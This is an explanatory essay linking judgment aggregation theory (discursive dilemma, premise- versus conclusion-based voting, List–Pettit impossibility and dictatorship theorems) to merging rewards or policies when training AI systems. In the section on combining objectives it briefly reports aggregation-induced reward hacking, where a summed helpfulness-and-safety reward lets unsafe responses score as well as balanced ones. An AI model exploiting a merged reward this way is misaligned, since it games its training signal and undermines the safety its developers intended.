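# Merging rewards or merging policies: premise-based and conclusion-based aggregation of AI objectives

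## Rewards, policies and the discursive dilemma

Developers often have to combine several objectives in one AI system. Users in different countries disagree about what a good answer looks like, and a company may want its assistant to be both helpful and safe, two aims that sometimes conflict. Each objective belongs to a stakeholder, which can be a person, a group or a criterion such as safety. Developers can merge the objectives and train one system on the result, or they can train a system for each stakeholder and merge the systems.

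A court or a hiring panel faces a similar choice. It can vote on the reasons for a decision and let the decision follow from them, or vote on the decision alone, and the two methods sometimes give opposite results. Judgment aggregation theory, which philosophers and economists developed in the early 2000s, studies such votes. Voting on reasons resembles merging objectives, and voting on the decision resembles merging finished systems, but the theory's theorems concern yes-or-no propositions, so applying any of them to AI requires further argument.

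### From human comparisons to a policy

A policy describes how a trained system behaves by giving the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt $x$, the actions are responses $y$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. A reward function $r(x,y)$ assigns a number to each response, and training makes responses with high numbers more likely.

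Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers usually learn the reward from people. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the standard pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a network that produces one score per response, so that the gaps between scores predict the annotators' picks. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that

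$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}.$$

Equal scores mean a coin toss, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison.

In the last step the developers train the policy to earn a high score from the reward model. The scores are only trustworthy for text roughly like the text that people judged, so developers also charge the policy for drifting away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model as it stood before this step. The objective is to find the policy that maximises

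$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler), which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part, and $\beta$ sets its strength. (Halpern and colleagues write the strength as $1/\beta$, so their $\beta$ runs the other way.) Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on training language models, derives the exact solution:

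$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Take two responses with rewards 1 and 0, to which the reference policy gives equal probability. With $\beta = 10$ the better response ends up with about 52% of the probability, with $\beta = 1$ it has 73%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ more than 99.99%. A weak penalty turns a small lead in reward into near certainty.

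Lambert reports that the penalty is disappearing from training recipes for agents that use tools, citing GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models trained without any KL term towards a reference model. The formula for $\pi^{*}$ does not hold for systems like these, so any result about merging that starts from it does not apply to them without more work.

The ordinary pipeline already merges stakeholders' preferences, a point central to the survey by Halpern and colleagues. When annotators disagree, a reward model with one score per response has to settle the disagreement, and the fitting procedure determines how, without anyone having chosen the rule. Merging rewards is therefore the default, whether or not developers think of it that way.

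### Two places to combine objectives

To merge rewards deliberately, developers combine the stakeholders' rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$ into one reward $R$, most simply the weighted sum $R = \sum_i w_i r_i$, and train one policy on $R$. In *APPA* (2026), for example, an aggregation rule combines several groups' rewards into one number, which replaces the usual single reward. The rest of the training algorithm is unchanged.

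That convenience has a drawback, which *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a projection from many dimensions to one. Suppose helpfulness and safety carry equal weight. A response that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety gets the same total as one that scores 0.5 for both, so the training algorithm can no longer distinguish the unsafe response from the balanced one.

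The training of Beam, a language model, is an example of merging policies. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training two experts separately, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. A third model, the student, is then trained to imitate both. The student writes its own responses, and one of the experts supplies the probabilities it would have given to each next word. This stage combines two finished behaviours rather than adding up rewards.

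There are four main ways to do the combining:

- Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the policies' probabilities, which is the same as picking one policy at random, with the weights as odds, and letting it answer.
- Log-linear pooling takes a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities and rescales it to sum to one.
- Averaging network weights works on the numbers inside the networks instead of on their outputs, and produces a new network whose parameters are the mean of the old ones.
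- Voting has each policy cast a ballot, either on the next action or on which whole policy to adopt.

Linear and log-linear pooling can differ a lot. Suppose one policy gives three responses the probabilities 0.79, 0.20 and 0.01, and a second gives them 0.01, 0.20 and 0.79. With equal weights, the linear pool is 0.40, 0.20, 0.40, so each policy's most likely response is twice as likely as the compromise in the middle. Log-linear pooling uses a geometric mean, which sharply lowers the probability of any response that one policy nearly rules out. The result is about 0.24, 0.53, 0.24, with the compromise as the most likely response.

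Log-linear pooling is more common in practice than its name would suggest. DeepSeek (2026), the Chinese laboratory, built its V4 models by training separate experts for fields such as mathematics and coding, and then training one student on more than ten of them. The student minimises a weighted sum of its KL distances to the experts, $\sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_i)$. If the weights sum to one, a line of algebra turns this, for any given prompt, into

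$$\sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_i) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \bar\pi) - \log Z, \qquad \bar\pi = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_i \pi_i^{\,w_i}.$$

Only the first term on the right depends on the student, and it is smallest when $\pi = \bar\pi$, the log-linear pool. A real student only approximates this pool, and DeepSeek also intends the student to follow whichever expert suits the task.

Averaging network weights needs no further training, but the merged model can lose much of what the separate models gained. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained six specialists from one model, and the specialists ended up far from it. They measured how much of the specialists' average improvement a merged model kept. A uniform average of the parameters kept 24.1%, and the best of the weight-merging methods they tried kept 42.3%. Their own recipe, which uses the average only as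 a starting point and then has the specialists teach the merged model, kept 97.0%. They note that averaging does much better when the specialists have stayed close to the model they started from.

Voting over single actions came before voting over whole policies. In *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (2015), a group of learners votes at every step, either with one vote each for a favourite action or with points for each action according to rank. This keeps a learner with numerically large rewards from dominating the others. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) show how to choose a collective policy for individuals with different reward functions, using approval voting and the Borda count, a points system based on rankings.

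The industrial mergers are a slightly awkward model for disagreement between people. Beam's developers choose the teacher by the type of task, so the two experts mostly do not give conflicting responses to the same prompt. Sorting prompts by topic does not help when stakeholders disagree about the same prompt. Halpern and colleagues describe a closer case, in which developers fit a separate reward model to each segment of the population, derive a policy from each, and draw from the mixture. This is linear pooling of policies based on people's preferences.

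Preferences can also be merged at more than two places. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, trained simulated humanoid robots to walk under five style preferences, such as low energy use and smooth motion, and combined the preferences at different stages of the training algorithm. The earliest stage is the reward, followed by the advantage, which estimates how much better an action is than the policy's usual performance, and then the loss, which is the quantity each update reduces. In one simulator, merging at the reward gave about three times the range of good trade-offs that later merging did, but in the other it gave the smallest range. In both, changing one preference disturbed the others more when the merging came early. All of these runs train a single policy instead of combining separate ones, so they are closer to merging rewards than to merging policies.

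### The tenure committee

A committee can face the same choice without using numbers. In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List give an example that they credit to Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz. A university committee has to decide whether a junior academic gets tenure. Under the university's rules, the candidate deserves tenure if and only if she is good at both teaching and research. The two requirements are the premises, tenure is the conclusion, and the "if and only if" clause is the connection rule, which fixes the conclusion once the premises are settled. Three members judge as follows.

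| | Good at teaching? | Good at research? | Tenure if and only if both? | Deserves tenure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each row is consistent except the last. Every member accepts the rule and applies it correctly to their own view of the candidate, yet majorities approve her teaching and research but refuse her tenure. This is the discursive dilemma, in which majorities accept every premise but reject the conclusion that follows from them.

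The committee can avoid contradicting itself in two ways. Under the premise-based procedure, it votes on the premises and derives the conclusion. Members 1 and 2 vote yes on teaching, and members 1 and 3 vote yes on research. Both premises pass two to one, so the committee grants tenure under its rule. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the committee votes only on tenure and takes no collective view of her teaching or research. Members 2 and 3 vote no, so the committee denies her tenure.

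So the same three opinions produce opposite verdicts, because the majority for teaching and the majority for research share only member 1. A larger committee does not prevent this. If 51 of 101 members approve the teaching, 51 approve the research, and only one approves both, the premise-based procedure grants tenure to a candidate whom the other 100 would turn down.

Neither procedure is obviously right. *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (List, 2006) connects them with two ideals of collective decision-making. On one view, a group owes the people it governs reasons as well as decisions, and those reasons should be coherent and the group's own. This favours the premise-based procedure. On the other view, people who disagree deeply about reasons can often still agree on what to do. For example, citizens may all want to protect a natural habitat, but an official declaration that they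 are doing so out of respect for God's creation would drive some of them away. This view favours voting on the conclusion and leaving the reasons private.

The puzzle comes from law, where Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described it in 1986 for courts with several judges, under the name "doctrinal paradox". In their best-known case, a defendant owes damages only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it, and the court can poll its judges issue by issue or on the verdict. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* lists earlier descriptions by Poisson in 1837 and the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921.) Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, explains what the later steps added. In 2001 the philosopher Philip Pettit extended the problem to any group that reasons its way to decisions and named it the "discursive dilemma". He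 also shifted attention from the clash between two voting methods to the contradiction within the set of propositions that the group accepts. In 2002 Christian List and Pettit formalized the problem by treating a voting method as a function from individual judgments to group judgments. They proved the first of many theorems showing that no such function has every property one would want.

### Agenda, judgment set, consistency, completeness

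The mathematical version rests on four terms, and the tenure table is enough to define them.

The agenda is the set of propositions the group must judge, together with their negations. The committee's agenda has eight propositions: "she is good at teaching", "she is good at research", "she deserves tenure", the connection rule, and the negation of each. A person's judgment set consists of the propositions on the agenda that they accept. Member 2's judgment set contains "she is good at teaching", the connection rule, and the negations of "she is good at research" and "she deserves tenure".

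A judgment set is consistent if everything in it can be true together. It is complete if it contains either the proposition or its negation for every proposition on the agenda. Of the sixteen ways to answer the four questions, eight are consistent, because the answers on teaching, research and tenure determine the answer on the connection rule. All three members have consistent and complete judgment sets, but the committee as a whole may not, depending on how it votes.

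| How the committee votes | What it accepts | Consistent? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on every proposition | Good teaching, good research, the rule, no tenure | No | Yes |
| Premise-based procedure | Good teaching, good research, the rule, tenure | Yes | Yes |
| Conclusion-based procedure | No tenure | Yes | No |

The results in the last two rows hold well beyond this example. Dietrich and List observe that when the conclusion requires all of the premises, or any one of them, the premise-based procedure always yields a consistent and complete set. The conclusion-based procedure always yields an incomplete one, because the group makes no judgment on the premises. Majority voting on every proposition works only for some combinations of opinions.

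Writers differ on whether the connection rule belongs on the agenda. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves it out for the court case and writes the conclusion as "$p$ and $q$", which cuts the agenda to six propositions. The majority judgments still contradict each other, because a majority accepts $p$, a majority accepts $q$, and a majority rejects "$p$ and $q$".

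## What counts as a premise and what as a conclusion

The university's rules determine which of the committee's questions are premises and which one is the conclusion. AI systems have no such rules, so anyone who compares training with voting has to assign the roles. Judgment aggregation theory does not assign them either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the majority judgments in the court case contradict each other whether or not anyone sorts them into premises and a conclusion. But the premise-based procedure requires that sorting, and *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) notes that some agendas do not divide that way.

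For AI there are at least three ways to assign the premises, the connection rule and the conclusion.

| | Premises | Connection rule | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading A | Whether an action meets each criterion, such as "lawful" or "serves the user" | The rule that combines the criteria | Whether to act |
| Reading B | How good each response is overall, which each stakeholder judges with a reward function | The optimiser, meaning the training that looks for the best policy | The policy |
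| Reading C | Written principles | The steps that turn principles into rewards and rewards into behaviour | The system's behaviour |

The choice matters because merging rewards is not a vote on premises under every reading.

### Reading A: criteria as premises

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to copy all the customer reviews from a competitor's website. The three overseers who decide how the assistant should treat such requests agree that it should act if and only if the action is lawful and serves the user, but they disagree about the facts. The second thinks the copying is lawful but the reviews would be useless, and the third thinks the reviews would be useful but the copying is illegal.

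| | Lawful? | Serves the user? | Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overseer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Overseer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

These judgments follow the same pattern as the tenure committee's. If the developers merge them criterion by criterion, "lawful" and "serves the user" each pass two to one, and an assistant trained on the merged judgments acts. If they instead train a separate policy on each overseer's judgments and follow the majority of the three policies, the assistant refuses.

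Evaluation systems already use the first half of this procedure. In *AsymmetryZero* (2026), a framework for turning experts' preferences into automatic tests, a panel of language models votes yes or no on each criterion. A criterion passes only with a strict majority, and the score is the total weight of the criteria that pass. If such a panel voted as the three overseers do, it would give the copying full marks, although two of its three members would refuse the request.

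The alternative is to ask each judge for one overall verdict, which loses the reasons. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) analyses a judge who compares two responses on a list of criteria at once. If there are ten criteria with equal weight, a difference on one of them counts for only a tenth of its size in the verdict, and the system trained on the verdict gets no information about which criterion decided it. The conclusion-based procedure loses the same information because it combines only the overall verdicts.

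### Reading B: stakeholders' rewards as premises

Developers often have only each stakeholder's overall reward function, without a list of criteria. Merging the reward functions then takes the place of the vote on premises.

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) object to the usual practice of asking people which of two patients should get an organ, because they think it confuses means with ends. Instead, they asked people to compare results for the whole system on goals such as fewer deaths on the waiting list, better survival after surgery and equity. About 40 questions per person were enough to estimate the weight that person gives each goal. They combined the answers into one utility function, a weighted sum of the goals, and used an optimiser to find a policy for it. Judged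 by that function, the current US policy achieves 66% of what a planner with perfect hindsight could, and the optimised policy achieves 95%. This does not show that merging people's goals is better than merging their policies, because the current US policy was not made by merging policies optimised for each participant.

Merging rewards and merging evaluations always agree for a policy that is already fixed. Alamdari and colleagues write the value of a policy $\pi$ to stakeholder $i$ as

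$$J_i(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\, R_i(s,a),$$

where $R_i(s,a)$ is the stakeholder's reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The occupancy measure $d_\pi(s,a)$ is how often the policy visits that pair of situation and action. It depends on the policy and the environment but not on anyone's reward, so the order of addition can be swapped:

$$\sum_i w_i J_i(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a) \sum_i w_i R_i(s,a) = J_R(\pi), \qquad R = \sum_i w_i R_i.$$

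A policy's value under a weighted sum of rewards equals the same weighted sum of its values under the separate rewards. A KL penalty does not change this if the weights sum to one and everyone uses the same penalty, because the penalty does not depend on the rewards. Evaluation therefore poses no dilemma, since developers get the same result whether they combine the rewards and then score the policy or have each stakeholder score it and then combine the scores.

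The two routes can give different results once each stakeholder's reward is optimised separately. Suppose each criterion in the overseers example scores 1 for yes and 0 for no, an overseer's reward for acting is the average of the two scores, and refusing is worth 0.6 to everyone. Acting is then worth 1 to the first overseer and 0.5 to each of the others. The average is 0.67, above 0.6, so a policy trained on the merged reward acts. If the policies are trained separately, the first overseer's policy acts and the other two refuse, so the majority refuses. The first overseer would gain 0.4 from acting and the others would lose only 0.1 each, but a separately trained policy shows only which option has the higher reward, not by how much.

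The same thing happens without any training if the overseers turn their numbers into votes. When asked whether acting is better than refusing, two of the three say no, even though acting has the higher average value. The equation covers sums of values, so it doesn't apply to a majority vote.

The dilemma can also arise when the rule for combining criteria is non-linear. Suppose each overseer gives acting a reward of 1 if they think both criteria hold and 0 otherwise. The three rewards for acting are then 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.33, so the policy trained on the merged reward refuses. If the overseers instead decide each criterion by majority vote, both criteria still pass, so acting gets a reward of 1 and the assistant acts.

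| Reward for acting | Merge the criteria by majority | Merge the overall rewards | Merge the policies by majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two scores | Act | Act | Refuse |
| 1 if both criteria hold, otherwise 0 | Act | Refuse | Refuse |

In the second row, merging rewards matches the conclusion-based procedure. Each overseer applies the connection rule privately before the rewards are added up, and the group never takes a view on lawfulness. Whether merging rewards resembles a vote on premises therefore depends on what the rewards measure. A separate reward for each criterion keeps the premises visible, but an overall reward may already be a conclusion.

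Premise-based and conclusion-based aggregation still give different results if the vote on each criterion is replaced with an average. The average score is 2/3 on both criteria, so multiplying the averages gives 4/9, while averaging the three overseers' products gives 1/3. The order of merging is guaranteed not to matter if scores are combined by weighted sums both across overseers and across criteria.

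Many reward designs use weighted sums across criteria, so a good score on one criterion can hide a failure on another, as already seen for helpfulness and safety. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to group criteria so that a response earns the group's reward only if it meets all of them. This protects a critical criterion, but it is also the kind of non-linear rule that makes the order of merging matter.

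### Reading C: written principles as premises

Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic, starts from a written list of principles called a constitution. As *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes, a language model is given a prompt, some of the principles and two responses, and its probability of choosing each response becomes training data for a reward model. Training on that reward then produces the policy. A group that votes on the principles is voting on premises two steps away from behaviour.

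The best-known attempt, now mainly of historical interest, is *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which asked 1,002 US adults to write rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's rules. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant entries, which left 275 statements. A clustering algorithm sorted the voters into two opinion groups. For each statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares. For example, 90% agreement in one group and 80% in the other gives 0.72. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, just above the score in the example.

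The published formula is stricter than a majority vote. Since neither share can exceed 1, a statement needed at least 72% estimated agreement in both groups to be included. More than a quarter of a group could still fail to agree, and any minority that the clustering missed had no protection. Critics have described the process as majority rule. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) objects that a majority chose the principles despite disagreement from substantial minorities, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points to divisive poll statements on which the majority won.

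Participants never voted on how the chatbot should answer a given prompt, so nobody can check whether a majority would have rejected the behaviour that their principles led to. It is also unclear how far the behaviour followed from the principles. The resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's constitution and did equally well on language and mathematics tests, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether it obeyed its constitution. A year later, *C3AI* (2025) reported that nobody had yet investigated whether such models follow a specific principle.

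A bigger problem for this reading is that a constitution usually lacks a connection rule. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) argue that a list of principles is "not yet an executable decision rule", because it doesn't specify what to do when the principles conflict. They had language models extract principles from three datasets of human choices between responses, then applied the same principles in two ways. In one, a language model read the whole list and picked a response. In the other, each principle counted as one vote and the majority decided. The two methods agreed on 73% of the comparisons, where random picks would agree on half. Rewriting the vaguer principles raised agreement to 78%.

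For roughly a quarter of the comparisons, the same premises led to different conclusions depending on who or what applied them. The premises themselves are part of the problem. When different models applied the same single principle, they agreed on 73% of the votes, and agreement within one model was only 81%. These principles came from data and not from a public vote, so agreement could be higher for a carefully drafted constitution.

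A recent successor keeps disagreement in the document. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose marking each provision of a national AI constitution as settled, contested or underdetermined. A contested provision carries a main wording and one or more minority wordings with equal standing, and the people who want that status have to show three things:

- The disagreement has survived informed discussion.
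- It belongs to a recognisable group and not just to individuals.
- It concerns values, so evidence could not settle it.

When a provision is underdetermined, for example because the laws of two countries conflict, the question stays open until someone uses the system. In judgment aggregation terms, the group no longer requires a complete set of judgments. The conclusion-based procedure also drops this requirement, but it settles the conclusion and leaves the premises open, while here the open premise leaves the conclusion open too. Beltoft and colleagues suggest that on a contested provision a model could present the range of views, use the main wording as a default, or hand the decision to a human.

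### Who has drawn the comparison

The closest precedent is in formal argumentation, the study of which arguments defeat which others. In *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019), each agent ranks a set of values, and the ranking determines which attacks between arguments succeed. A group can merge the rankings or merge the patterns of successful attacks, and the paper explicitly compares the conflict between these methods to the discursive dilemma. It also notes that several rankings can justify the same pattern, much as several reward functions can lead to the same best policy. Its setting involves no learning or rewards. *The Jiminy Advisor* (2018) applies formal argumentation to machine ethics. It puts a "moral council" inside the system, with a representative for each stakeholder. The council works out a moral agreement from the stakeholders' norms and arguments, merging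 reasons before the system acts.

In alignment research, the survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) comes closest to Reading C. It describes Constitutional AI as a move from merging preferences to aggregating judgments about principles and their applications, and it cites List and Pettit's 2002 paper for the concern with consistency and completeness. It does not prove any results about the case.

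Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, instead treat the choice of a constitution as multi-winner voting, in which the candidates are values and people elect a fixed number of them. They also point out that Collective Constitutional AI came with no formal guarantees. Which model fits depends on whether the propositions constrain each other. List observes that a group can take majority votes on unconnected propositions without risking contradiction, so an election is enough for choosing among independent principles. Judgment aggregation becomes relevant when the group also has views on the behaviour that the principles imply.

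Conitzer and colleagues also cite List and Pettit, as a warning that careless aggregation can produce logically inconsistent conclusions. One of their proposals closely resembles Reading A. People would justify their rankings of responses by how well each response satisfies principles from a fixed list, and the system would learn a separate rating for each principle and a rule for combining the ratings. But they treat the principles as voters, whereas in Reading A people vote on whether each principle is satisfied. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) drew a similar distinction earlier, between a system that responds to people's differing views in real time and one whose principles people first agree on by voting and discussion.

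None of these works treats the optimiser as a connection rule, and the overseers are an invented example. The linearity equation follows directly from the formula that Alamdari and colleagues use, but using it to locate the dilemma is new. Readings A and B should therefore count as analogies, because they rest on worked cases, not on a general theorem that turns results about votes into results about training.

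### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike propositions, reward functions cannot contradict each other. Any weighted sum of reward functions is another reward function, and a system can be trained on it, so merging rewards never produces an inconsistent result like the last row of the overseers' table. But the merged reward can still conflict with the merged policy. A developer could announce the merged reward as the system's goal and deploy the merged policy, which might not be the policy that best serves that goal. Theorems about consistent sets of judgments do not directly cover this conflict.

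Developers could make the theorems apply by turning every score into a yes or a no. They would not have to use majority voting, since *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) mentions a wider class of premise-based procedures that settle the premises by other rules. But the conversion loses information, and *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) notes that yes-or-no scoring leaves many responses tied. Graded scores avoid the ties but can distort the weights of the criteria. If a judge separates good from bad responses by a wider margin on one criterion than on another, the first counts for more even if both have the same official weight.

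The scale of a reward is also arbitrary. Alamdari and colleagues point out that doubling all of one stakeholder's rewards leaves that stakeholder's own best policy unchanged but can change the policy trained on the sum. Merging rewards has no built-in equivalent of the rule that each committee member gets one vote, however strongly they feel.

Tenure is a single decision, but a policy consists of many linked decisions. The analogy therefore leaves it unclear whether "voting on the conclusion" means voting on each action or on whole policies.

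The committee members also share one connection rule and apply it without error. Overseers of an AI may combine the same criteria differently, with one demanding that an action be lawful and another willing to trade a small legal risk for a large benefit. Training adds further errors, since it only approximates the best policy for a reward. When a merged system behaves badly, the cause may be how developers merged the objectives or how they trained the system on them, and the behaviour alone may not reveal which.

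Finally, a committee knows exactly what its members said, whereas a learned reward is an estimate. As Halpern and colleagues describe, a small group of annotators compares a few responses to a few prompts, and the reward model has to extend their choices to new responses, new prompts and the rest of the population. Any guarantee about merging therefore covers the estimated rewards, not what the stakeholders want. It also may not carry over to behaviour, because a reward model with good aggregation properties can still produce a policy without them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also reports a warning by the researchers Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig that the model changes while people are still judging its responses, which changes the alternatives they are voting on.

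## Why no rule has every desirable property

Majority voting on every question can make the tenure committee contradict itself, and the two procedures that avoid the contradiction reach opposite verdicts. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) proved that no better voting method exists if a few plausible conditions must all hold. Their theorem concerns yes-or-no judgments, and a similar one covers votes over policies. Neither theorem rules out weighted sums of rewards.

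### List and Pettit's theorem

An aggregation rule takes a judgment set from each person and returns one for the group. The theorem is about four conditions on such a rule:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every combination of consistent and complete individual judgment sets.
- Collective rationality: the group's judgment set is always consistent and complete.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if two people swap their judgment sets.
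- Systematicity: if exactly the same people accept two propositions, the group accepts both or neither. This combines independence with equal treatment of all propositions.

Majority voting in a group of odd size satisfies all of these except collective rationality. The theorem shows that every other rule also violates at least one of them, provided the agenda contains two unconnected propositions $p$ and $q$, their conjunction "$p$ and $q$", and the negations of all three.

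The three members of the tenure committee are enough for the proof. Let $p$ be "good at teaching" and $q$ "good at research". The connection rule is fixed, so deserving tenure means "$p$ and $q$". Members 1 and 2 accept $p$, members 1 and 3 accept $q$, and members 2 and 3 accept "not ($p$ and $q$)". Under anonymity and systematicity together, whether the group accepts a proposition can depend only on how many members accept it. Two members accept each of these three propositions, so the group must accept all three or none of them.

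- If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because $p$ and $q$ together imply "$p$ and $q$".
- If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept the three negations: not $p$, not $q$, and "$p$ and $q$". That is a contradiction too.

The argument doesn't depend on two votes out of three being enough to win, so it also rules out stranger methods, such as siding with the minority. Adding people in pairs, one who accepts both $p$ and $q$ and one who rejects both, extends the argument to any larger odd group, because each pair gives each of the three propositions one more supporter. The proof for even groups is shorter. If half the members accept $p$, then $p$ and its negation have equal support, so the group has to accept both or neither.

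Systematicity is the condition critics attack. List and Pettit concede that it is more controversial than the others, and Mongin (2012) calls it questionable in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*. A committee may have good reasons to use a different voting rule for tenure than for teaching. Later theorems therefore require only independence, which allows each proposition its own voting rule.

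### How a dictator emerges

Dropping anonymity allows only dictatorships on the same agendas, meaning rules that always copy one fixed person's judgment set (Pauly and van Hees 2006, as reported in List and Puppe 2007, *Judgment Aggregation: A Survey*).

The tenure agenda shows how a dictator arises. A coalition is winning if the group accepts a proposition whenever exactly the coalition's members accept it. Under systematicity, the same coalitions win on every proposition. We also assume that the group accepts any proposition everybody accepts. The argument, a simple case of a proof in Endriss (2016), *Judgment Aggregation*, has three steps.

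1. Take any coalition and the people outside it. Exactly one of the two wins, because the group must accept either a proposition or its negation, and cannot accept both.
2. If two coalitions win, their overlap wins. Let one coalition accept the teaching and the other accept the research. Only people in both coalitions accept tenure. The group accepts both premises, so it has to accept tenure as well, with no support outside the overlap.
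3. Keep taking overlaps until no smaller winning coalition exists. This coalition cannot be empty, because everyone together wins. If it had two or more members, one could be split off. By step 1, either that person wins alone or everyone else wins without them, and by step 2 either case produces a smaller winning coalition. So it has one member, who always gets their way.

Under independence alone, a coalition could win on teaching and lose on tenure, but logical connections between propositions can rule this out. Suppose that accepting one proposition forces the group to accept another, given further propositions that everyone accepts. If a coalition accepts both propositions and everyone else rejects both, the coalition must win on the second whenever it wins on the first. When a chain of such steps leads from every proposition on the agenda to every other, the agenda is "totally blocked",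 and independence again amounts to systematicity.

| Result | What the rule must satisfy, besides universal domain and collective rationality | Agenda | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and Pettit (2002) | Anonymity, systematicity | Contains $p$, $q$, "$p$ and $q$" | None |
| Pauly and van Hees (2006) | Systematicity | Same | Dictatorships |
| Dietrich and List (2007) | Systematicity, unanimity | Some minimal inconsistent set has three or more members; even-number condition | Dictatorships |
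| Nehring and Puppe (2005) | Independence, unanimity, monotonicity | Totally blocked | Dictatorships |
| Dokow and Holzman (2005) | Independence, unanimity | Totally blocked; even-number condition | Dictatorships |

Unanimity here means that if everyone submits the same judgment set, the group adopts it. Monotonicity means that an accepted proposition stays accepted when it gains a supporter. A minimal inconsistent set is a set of propositions that can't all be true together, but removing any one of them leaves a set that can. For the committee, "good at teaching, good at research, no tenure" is such a set. If every minimal inconsistent set on an agenda has only two members, majority voting always gives a consistent result for groups of odd size. Endriss notes that checking a large agenda for this property is computationally very hard.

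The even-number condition requires the agenda to contain a minimal inconsistent set that becomes consistent when an even number of its members are negated. This excludes an agenda with only $a$, $b$ and "$a$ if and only if $b$", which is an exception because a group of odd size can use the parity rule, which accepts a proposition if an odd number of people accept it. The outcome is always consistent, but one extra supporter can defeat a proposition, so few groups would want the rule. Nehring and Puppe exclude it by requiring monotonicity.

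### When the connection rule is itself up for a vote

Whether the tenure committee falls under the dictatorship theorems depends on whether the connection rule is on the agenda.

If the rule for granting tenure is fixed, the agenda is not totally blocked. Accepting tenure forces the group to accept the teaching, but no chain leads from any "no" to a "yes". The committee can therefore require unanimity for a yes and answer no otherwise. Everyone accepts tenure exactly when everyone accepts both the teaching and the research, so the three answers are always consistent. In the original example, the committee would say no to all three questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the court's agenda among those that leave only dictatorships, which is too strong, since the unanimity rule meets all the conditions the encyclopedia gives and has no dictator.

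The rule is still unattractive, because a single dissenter can block a favourable judgment on any issue, but List and Puppe report that there are few alternatives. When premises fix the conclusion, every independent and monotonic rule that respects unanimity is oligarchic, meaning that a fixed set of people decides when they agree and a default answer applies when they do not. Under this rule, the oligarchy is the whole committee and the default is no.

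If members also vote on the connection rule, the agenda becomes totally blocked and meets the even-number condition, so dictatorships are the only rules left. For example, the unanimity rule fails on the following judgments.

| | Good at teaching? | Good at research? | Tenure if and only if both? | Deserves tenure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
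| Member 3 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes only if all say yes | No | No | No | No |

In ordinary propositional logic, an "if and only if" statement is true whenever both sides are false. In the last row, the teaching and tenure are both rejected, so the connection rule cannot consistently be rejected too.

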